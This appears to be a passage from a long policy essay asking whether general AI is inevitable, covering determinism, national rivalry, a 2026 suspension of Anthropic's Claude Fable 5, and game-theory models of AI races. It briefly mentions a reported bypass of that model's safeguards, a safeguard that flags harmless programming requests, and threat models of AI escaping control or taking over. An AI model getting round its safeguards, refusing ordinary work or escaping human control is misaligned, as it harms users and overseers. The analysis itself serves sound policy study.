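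Barnett and colleagues also have an example from AI itself. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That gap is short, but much of the compute for frontier models exists because AI companies ordered it, and a government could limit those orders. By contrast, Hall and Héroult, who independently found the modern way to make aluminium in 1886, relied on electric generators that engineers had developed largely for other purposes, so preventing cheap aluminium would have meant holding back electricity as well. Determinists can reply that other customers also pay for better chips and that better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs, so a limit would have to get stricter over time.

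To explain why societies have given up some technologies, the essay argues that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone much of an advantage. It treats nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute, as the real test, and many countries built them. It concludes that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. This version of the argument is better than the one about the stream, because it can be tested against the history of abandoned technologies. But it relies on pressure from rivals, and hardly at all on the order in which inventions depend on one another.

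They also concede that delay and regulation may be possible, so their readers still have a choice about timing. The essay urges readers to speed up automation for the sake of medical cures and abundance, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also practice differential development, which means choosing to develop some technologies faster than others. A determinist might object that this changes only the order in which technologies arrive, but the order can matter a great deal. For example, a vaccine that arrives a year before an epidemic saves people who would have died if it had come a year later than the epidemic.

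Not all determinists share the founders' enthusiasm. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, worries about AI because of determinism, and doubts that citizens will live well under governments that no longer need their labour.

### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationists look to physics for a deeper cause of technological progress. Their movement formed online in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. They draw on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system does not decrease. They also draw on the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, who suggested that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse that energy well. Accelerationists infer that the universe favours life, then markets, then AI, because each captures more energy than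 what came before. They also conclude that people should help this process along.

The inference is poor. The second law holds equally well in a world without general AI, since sunlight ends up as waste heat whether it powers a data centre or warms a rock. England's proposal concerns the kinds of structure that are likely to form under given conditions, and nobody has used it to derive a particular machine or predict when one would appear. Accelerationists could make the weaker claim that civilisations that use more energy tend to outgrow those that use less. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition between societies, and the physics adds no support for it.

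### The theories of history behind AI forecasts

Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree more about the history of technology than about AI. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, with sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain and weak ones think it probable. The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini claim that science cannot settle any of these questions.

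Two forecasters, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, have long disagreed about the third. Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks that each new technology starts a steeper curve, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. Both kinds of curve have produced poor forecasts. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that technical progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

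Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who believes general AI is on the horizon must defend machine intelligence, the constancy of history over the long term and continued exponential progress. That asks too much of an ordinary forecaster, who can expect general AI within ten years because models have improved quickly and companies are paying for further improvement, without any theory of the whole history of technology. Progress need not be exponential either, as long as it doesn't level off too soon. Some of the sceptical arguments in the paper, which dates from January 2025, also look weaker now. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that systems that learn from humans will not outperform them. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which only about a tenth of the human contestants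 did. This is evidence against Acemoglu's view, at least in mathematics.

Their criticism succeeds against people who claim certainty. Claiming that general AI will arrive under any policy requires a theory of how societies will treat the technology for as long as the policy might last, and a few years of test results don't provide one. The determinists' candidate for such a theory is competition. Fisher and Severini trace its place in the debate to Vinge, who in 1983 declared a coming technological transformation inevitable and ten years later added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. He was then predicting what rivals would do as well as what machines would become, and what rivals do depends on what they believe about the danger and about each other.

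## The argument from competition between nations and the internet analogy

A government that fears general AI may still want it before its rivals get it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that work toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of it. He thought that each advance in automation brought such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

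The argument has four steps:

1. General AI would make the country that has it richer and stronger in war.
2. A country that gives it up while others build it will fall behind them.
3. Every country able to build it knows this, and knows that the others know it too.
4. So none of them will give it up.

General AI could arrive even if only one country kept developing it. If the United States stopped and China didn't, development would continue and Americans would have no say in how it was done. But this argument applies only to a country that stops alone, so it leaves open whether rivals would stop together.

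Vinge seems to rule that out as well, since he imagines all the governments afraid at once. But if they all forbid the work, "someone else" must be a government that cheats or a private group that defies every government. In 1993 the private group was easier to imagine, and Vinge even thought that large computer networks might "wake up" without anyone planning it. Today no private group could pay for a frontier model if every state opposed it. If cheaper chips changed that, the argument would depend on how fast costs fall as well as on rivalry.

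Vinge called the outcome an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. But even he didn't think choices were pointless. He compared people to whoever sets off an avalanche, who can't stop it once it moves but has some freedom over how it starts.

Current versions of the argument are blunter. In December 2025 ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence, arguing that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind those that embrace new tools. That claim is too sweeping, because the United States went on leading the world in biomedical research after President George W. Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001. ITIF could reply that stem cells were a small part of biology, whereas general AI would affect every industry and every army. An opinion piece, the Washington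 Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, adds that China would not reciprocate an American slowdown and that the leading country will write the rules for everyone else. Observers disagree about whether China is racing toward general AI at all, but even the suspicion gives American officials a reason to keep going.

### How rivalry selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the argument, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in a 2015 paper on technological determinism. People choose technologies for many reasons, including religion, taste and habit. But their societies also compete, and those that adopt technologies bringing wealth and military strength tend to conquer the others, beat them in trade or frighten them into copying. Eventually, most surviving societies use the technologies that give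 power, whatever their members originally wanted. People can therefore have real choices within one country and one decade even though the long-run result looks determined.

Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese leaders concluded that they could not stay independent without steamships, railways and a modern army, and they acquired all of these within a few decades. Competition did eventually push Japan to adopt new technology, but only after two centuries in which no rival had pressed it hard. The United States and China watch each other with satellites and spies, and neither can expect to go that long without pressure from a rival.

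Dafoe's mechanism works only where a country suffers for abstaining. Most rich countries have no nuclear weapons and haven't suffered much for it. According to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 Washington Free Beacon article that opposes any pause, most American allies stopped short of building the bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. An ally without general AI might accept a similar promise, but the United States and China have no one to make them that promise.

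The argument also requires that the technology strengthen its owners. If general AI escaped its builders' control, it would give them no advantage, and selection would favour those who had not built it, assuming anyone survived. Societies can usually learn from a neighbour's mistake, but with a technology that could kill everyone the first time it goes wrong, governments would have to act on what they believe about the danger beforehand. Governments that think general AI is controllable will be just as eager to build it if they are wrong.

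### What a six-month lead would be worth

In his TED talk, Harris presents falling behind as irreversible. He asks what the Russians or the Chinese would do if they heard that a company in Silicon Valley was about to deploy a superintelligent AI, which could wage war "with unprecedented power". He calls this a winner-take-all scenario, in which being six months ahead of the competition means being at least 500,000 years ahead.

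The figure of 500,000 years is half a year multiplied by Harris's millionfold speedup. It is how long a person would need to do the thinking that the leader's machine could do in six months, and it assumes that the rival has only human thinkers during that time. A machine twenty times as fast as a person would do ten years of human work in the same six months. Once the rival switches on an equally fast machine, the gap stops growing, and the rival can start to close it by stealing or copying the leader's results.

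The lead's importance depends on whether it gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. But it had few bombs at first, and its leaders chose not to attack. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could disable a rival's missiles without firing a shot, but if it could, domination might become much easier.

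Even rumours of such a breakthrough could start a race, and Harris thinks they could make the species "go berserk". If he is right, being ahead is also dangerous, because a country that expects permanent defeat in six months has little to lose by bombing the leader's data centres now. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to reassure its rivals, perhaps through an agreement that both sides can check. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason countries have both to race and to seek an agreement that makes racing unnecessary.

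### The comparison with a country that has no internet

Some people compare a nation that renounces AI to one cut off from the internet. Its companies would lose customers, its scientists would miss what everyone else was reading, and its young people would leave. In June 2026, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI critical infrastructure, as essential as electricity or the internet, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

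Disconnection is expensive. Deloitte estimated in a 2016 study for Facebook that a highly connected country would lose about $23.6 million a day for every 10 million inhabitants if its internet went down. That is $2.36 a person, or roughly 2 per cent of a rich country's daily output. The estimate is for a temporary shutdown, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a permanent one. People who expect the internet back tomorrow can postpone purchases, which lowers the daily cost of a short shutdown. But people who know it will never return will build substitutes and so reduce the loss.

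North Korea comes closest to having permanently disconnected from the internet. Most of its citizens can use only a closed domestic network, and South Korea's central bank estimated that average income in the South was about thirty times that in the North in 2023. But North Korea was already poor, and had been through a famine, before most of the world went online. Central planning and sanctions explain much of the gap, and nobody can say how much the lack of internet access adds to it. North Korea's government also kept its own access to the internet. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Dafoe's mechanism would predict that even a state this isolated would keep the part of the technology that brought it money and power.

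China restricted the internet and prospered. Its censors block Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and many foreign newspapers, yet its output per person has grown roughly fivefold since 2000, after inflation. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba built their own services behind the filter. A country can evidently reject a large part of a valuable technology without ruining its economy. But more than a billion Chinese people use the internet every day, so the example is much better evidence that a country can choose among kinds of AI than that it can do without AI altogether.

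The internet analogy is even weaker as an argument that a country must build general AI itself. Almost every country that uses the internet got it from elsewhere. Likewise, a country could stop trying to advance the frontier of AI and still let its hospitals and factories use the AI that already exists. The Internet Society notes that using AI depends on a stable internet, so losing the internet would be worse than losing today's AI, because a disconnected country would lose most of its AI too. Until somebody builds general AI, a country that declines to build it isn't going without a technology that its neighbours have.

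The internet is also valuable mainly because other people use it. A country that disconnected would be poorer even if it had no rivals, and if every country disconnected, all would be poorer. That supports the argument from value, but the argument from competition is about relative position. If no country built general AI, none would fall behind for lack of it.

General AI also differs from the internet in how dangerous it could be. The internet has helped criminals and spies, but connecting to it never threatened a country's survival. *Artificial intelligence requires our full attention*, an op-ed in the Observer-Reporter, a regional American newspaper, points out that the internet shares information, whereas AI interprets information and acts on it. If general AI could destroy the country that builds it, countries would have a reason to give it up that they never had with the internet.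 A believer in inevitability has a good answer here, which is that a country that abstained alone would still face the danger from everyone else's AI and would forgo the benefits as well. This makes abstaining alone look even worse than the internet comparison suggests, but it makes an agreement between countries not to build general AI look better.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, many countries suddenly lost access to a frontier model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it three days later to suspend access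 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei about a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, replied that the method uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

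The order singled out no country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again after 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Ordinary users had been without Fable 5 for about nineteen days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

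Britain asked for an exemption from the ban over the first weekend. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Labour MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Key (2026) warned that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build on American models would always lag behind their American rivals.

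The French politician Gabriel Attal called Anthropic America's "Strait of Hormuz", after the shipping lane that Iran can close (The New World, *What happens if America shuts off your AI?*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's digital commissioner, protested that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026, in German). A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

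These reactions support part of the argument from competition. Politicians who lost access to a frontier model wanted their own, even though the loss was brief and an ally caused it. But building one is much harder. Nine days before the order, the Commission had published plans for an estimated €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres and software over a decade, but it has not settled who will pay. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok calls for a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute answers that Europe cannot build competitors to Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

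Röttger's proposal is a reminder that most rich countries already do without a frontier model of their own and buy access instead, which works as long as someone will sell it. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. She told Nolan that talk of being left behind benefits the people developing the technology. She is probably right that it benefits them, but the warning could still be true.

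The suspension was much milder than losing the internet. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its competitors' models. They also hadn't chosen to give anything up, since another government made the decision for them. Nineteen days without the newest model can't show how much a country would lose by abstaining for the long term.

The order is more informative about the government that gave it. American officials believed they were competing with China, yet they withdrew the country's most capable public model three days after its release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Competition did not prevent restraint, but it did create pressure to end it. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to drop the curbs,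 noting that a comparable Chinese model was still freely available. Investors warned that Chinese developers were using the time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*, and Lutnick presented the eventual approval as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. Anthropic had also trained a better safeguard by then, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. The order restricted who could use a finished model and left Anthropic free to keep building the next one.

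### Whether a careful country loses the race

Politicians often use competition to argue against safety rules, which is different from arguing against a ban. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight so that it can win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that nations are competing and asks whether deregulation would make them more secure. He thinks the case for deregulation rests on three false promises.

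The first promise is a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Test scores don't translate directly into military strength, but such rapid change weakens the case for giving up safety for a permanent advantage. It also weakens Harris's scenario, in which the leader must turn a lead of a few months into an unassailable position before its rivals catch up.

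The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri says that clear rules often help companies because uncertainty about liability paralyses them, and that environmental standards created the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates the role of the standards, and much of the research he draws on concerns pollution, where a company can comply by inventing a cleaner engine. AI safeguards, by contrast, can make a product worse. For example, the safeguard that Anthropic added to Fable 5 to satisfy the government also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Rules like this won't make a country lose a race between superpowers, but they do make a model slightly more annoying to use.

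Abiri's argument is strongest on the third promise, national security. When a company rushes out a powerful model, its country's enemies can use it to run propaganda campaigns or design biological weapons. In the long run, a race could lead a government to deploy general AI that it can't control, and then its speed would be of no use to it. He concludes that when each nation races for advantage, all of them become more vulnerable.

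None of this refutes the inevitability claim, and Abiri's point about rapid spread partly supports it. If rivals can match the leader within months, the leader can't prevent general AI by stopping on its own. How long it can hold back before rivals catch up depends on the size of its lead. If American developers are six months ahead, a safety rule that delays them by two months still leaves them four months ahead, while a complete halt would use up the lead in six months.

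That calculation assumes that the followers would keep the same pace without a leader to copy. The New World describes "distillation", in which Chinese developers send millions of requests to Anthropic's models and learn from the answers. If much of their progress comes this way, an American halt would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than calculated. It would still end eventually, because they have their own researchers and chips.

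### Stopping alone and stopping together

The Washington Free Beacon ends its case against a pause with the sentence "Unilateral disarmament does not work". ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence altogether, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* uses the same phrase against a ban on new American data centres. It argues that the prohibition must reach beyond the United States, because a plan that leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence can't prevent it. Both sources think that stopping alone would fail, but they disagree about whether countries could stop together.

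The Free Beacon also argues against a treaty by pointing out that four countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, in addition to the five that already had them. Most historians think that one of the four, Israel, built its first bomb before the treaty came into force. Three or four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is still a failure if the aim was to have none. With general AI, even one might be too many, so the comparison supports a treaty less than its supporters would like.

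Cheating may also be easier to hide than with nuclear weapons, as Sharpe conceded. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that a breach would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. That is too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which use as much electricity as a city and need buildings that satellites can photograph. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the machines or their records. Without that access, two governments that both preferred a joint stop to a race might race anyway, each afraid that the other had already started. Better inspection would not be enough if either government preferred winning the race to a joint stop.

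## What game theory says about racing and holding back

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its models describes governments that would rather win the race than stop together. Another describes governments that would rather stop together but don't trust each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The name comes from a story in which police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Informing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice for each suspect whether or not the other informs. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet.

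In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the other will help will wait for the stag, but one who waits alone goes hungry. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither hunter would gain by switching alone. Either both hunt the stag or both chase hares, and they may end up with hares even though both prefer the stag.

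People who think a race to general AI is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objected in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people often apply the arms-race model without checking that it fits. She argued that if the technology is likely to kill whoever builds it, racing isn't in even a selfish builder's interest. In less extreme cases, whether racing makes sense depends on details such as how much danger one's own haste adds.

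### A race with a chance of catastrophe

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If at least one races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each loses L = 100. Otherwise, the winner gains W = 10 and the loser loses 10. A lone racer always wins, and two racers are equally likely to win. If both hold back, both get 0. These numbers are invented. Because the game is symmetrical, one state's average payoffs are enough to describe it.

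| The state | Its rival | The state's payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds | 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −12 |
| Holds | Races | −10 − 90p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Races | Races | −100p | −5 | −20 |

If the rival races, the state should race too at any risk of catastrophe below 100 per cent, because the risk is the same either way and racing gives it an even chance of the prize. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when 10 − 110p is greater than zero, which means p must be below W/(W + L), or 10/110, about 9.1 per cent.

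If the risk is below 9.1 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 5 per cent, both states race and get −5 each, when they could both have had 0 by holding back. Above 9.1 per cent, the game is a stag hunt with two equilibria: both states race or both hold back. At 20 per cent, neither state would race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to.

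The threshold depends on how large the prize is relative to the catastrophe. The threshold would be about 1 per cent if L were 1,000, and 50 per cent if the prize were as large as the catastrophe. So two governments could agree exactly on the risk and still disagree about whether to race, because one wants the prize more.

The example so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that the risk is 20 per cent with one racer and a higher figure, q, with two. A state whose rival is racing then gets −100q if it races too and −28 if it holds back. If q is above 28 per cent, the state should hold back even when its rival races. It should also hold back when its rival does, so holding back is then the dominant strategy and the states don't need a treaty.

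The combined risk from two projects can easily exceed 28 per cent. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. When the risks are independent, holding back is the dominant strategy once the risk from one project passes 10 per cent, so the game is a stag hunt only when that risk is between 9.1 and 10 per cent. How much risk a second project adds depends on where the danger comes from. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the first one built may be fatal and a second project changes little. If the danger comes from haste, or from war between the racers, a second racer could add a great deal.

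One unhurried developer may be fairly safe even if two hurried ones are not. If the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two, each state prefers to race if the other holds back (a payoff of 4.5 against 0) and to hold back if the other races (−14.5 against −20). Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other until one swerves. In equilibrium one state holds back, which prevents a race, but the other still builds superintelligence.

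### How much trust holding requires

In the original stag hunt, with a risk of 20 per cent, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold. If it puts that probability at t, it expects −28(1 − t) from holding and −12t − 20(1 − t) from racing, so holding is better when t is above 40 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent the state would need to be 90 per cent confident that its rival will hold, while at a risk of 50 per cent it would need to be only 10 per cent confident. States that think the technology is very dangerous can therefore hold without trusting each other much.

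In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue that even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint possible. With the payoffs in their example, a state should hold if it sees a better than one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold. But the confidence a state needs depends heavily on how much it fears losing. If the loser in the worked game loses 100 instead of 10, making defeat as bad as catastrophe, the confidence needed at a 20 per cent risk rises from 40 to about 79 per cent.

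Inspections can help even in the prisoner's dilemma if they catch cheating early. At a risk of 5 per cent, a state that secretly races alone gains 4.5, but it gets −5 if its rival finds out early enough to join on equal terms. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early discovery exceeds about 47 per cent. Discovery a week before the finish would be useless, because the rival could no longer catch up.

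### When racers choose how careful to be

Real developers also decide how many precautions to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

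In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

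When μ = 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. With that value and e = 1, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information raises the risk of disaster because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity cuts the two-team risks of 33 and 42 per cent to 19 and 23 per cent. Adding teams makes disaster less likely if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because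 only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats many others.

Later work complicates the result about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which states that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In this model, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. According to the paper, a state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into speed. That is a good reason to be suspicious of rumours that the other side is about to win.

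Political scientists also disagree about this in less mathematical terms. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before general AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage responds that speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security to keep up. The models give each some support, since openness can calm a race with a clear leader but may make a close and decisive one worse.

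Trailing states have a choice as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may use it while still behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could keep a laggard out of the race, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. Neither side needs an outside power to make the other comply. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a laggard that is nearly level would rather try to win, and a leader that is far ahead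 sees little reason to share its discoveries.

These models are more useful for judging how dangerous a race would be than whether one is inevitable. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, some team always builds the AI because no team can choose to stay out. The model does help show how much risk a second team adds. A team with no competitors could take every precaution, so all the danger in the model comes from competition. This surely understates the risk from a lone team, which might not know which precautions work.

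### Whether a decisive advantage makes racing a mistake

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They argue that a country that races still faces three dangers, one after another.

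The first is war, since a country that expects permanent defeat may attack the leader before the leader finishes. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to work in secret, but a project that size is hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

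A country that avoids war could still lose control of the AI it builds. A decisive advantage requires AI that improves faster than rivals can follow, which also leaves researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. Even a superintelligence that obeys its owners would threaten a democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower the country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that both states would rather hold back than race, which makes the game a stag hunt.

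The argument is good, but a decisive advantage raises the prize as well as the danger. If a government values ruling the world enough, W is large, and the threshold below which racing dominates may be 50 per cent or more. Katzke and Futerman keep the prize small by assuming that governments want to survive, not dominate. That assumption is fair in reply to people who say America must race purely in self-defence, but the argument won't persuade a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake.

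Even purely defensive governments may race. In an example from the paper, the United States thinks it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it built superintelligence now. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds to take the smaller risk. The problem is a lack of trust, since inspections that lowered the 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision.

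*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with payoffs that represent the view of people who favour racing, then changes one outcome at a time until the game becomes a stag hunt.

| After taking account of | Both hold | Race alone | Both race | Hold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
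| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Haste lowers the value of a mutual race by making several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. Racing also undermines research meant to make AI safe. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

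They lower the value of racing alone because an advantage may depend on being many steps ahead, and a rival that steals the leader's model can close the gap. Racing is still weakly dominant after this change, although they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government worried that its rival might race would race too.

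The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks and build trust. Anyone who thinks a race is inevitable will deny that it would. But their numbers also understate the danger of racing, because they lower the payoff only when both states race, although a lone racer could cause a catastrophe too. In the worked game, the risk from a lone racer is enough to produce a stag hunt without any extra benefit from cooperation.

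They also reply that a government that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race too, an effect that no table of fixed payoffs can represent. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

### If every government understood the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concludes that a country that understood this would have no incentive to race and would want to help enforce a treaty, out of fear for its own citizens' lives.

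If their premise is true and every government believes it, the conclusion follows, because at p = 100 per cent there is no prize to win. But it is hard to get every government to believe it. Suppose that one state in the worked game puts the risk at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5 per cent. The rival will race whatever the first state does, because at 5 per cent racing dominates. The worried state knows this and has to choose between −28 for holding back and −20 for racing, so it races too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

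Two states might still race even if they privately agreed about the risk. Each might put it at 20 per cent but believe that the other puts it at 5 per cent. Each would then expect the other to race, and so would race too.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* partly concedes the point. It allows that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the worked game, trying would not even be reckless, because a 5 per cent risk is below the threshold. The page answers that a coalition of frightened powers could threaten the optimistic state, with military force if necessary. That state gains 4.5 by racing alone in the worked game, so an expected punishment worth more than that would stop it. Enforcement therefore requires agreement among the strongest countries, but not among all countries. If the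 optimist is the United States or China, the others may be unable or unwilling to punish it.

The page also points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them against its enemies, because nobody would win a nuclear war. This offers less comfort about superintelligence, because North Korea did build the weapons and relies on never having to use them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, just building superintelligence would be fatal.

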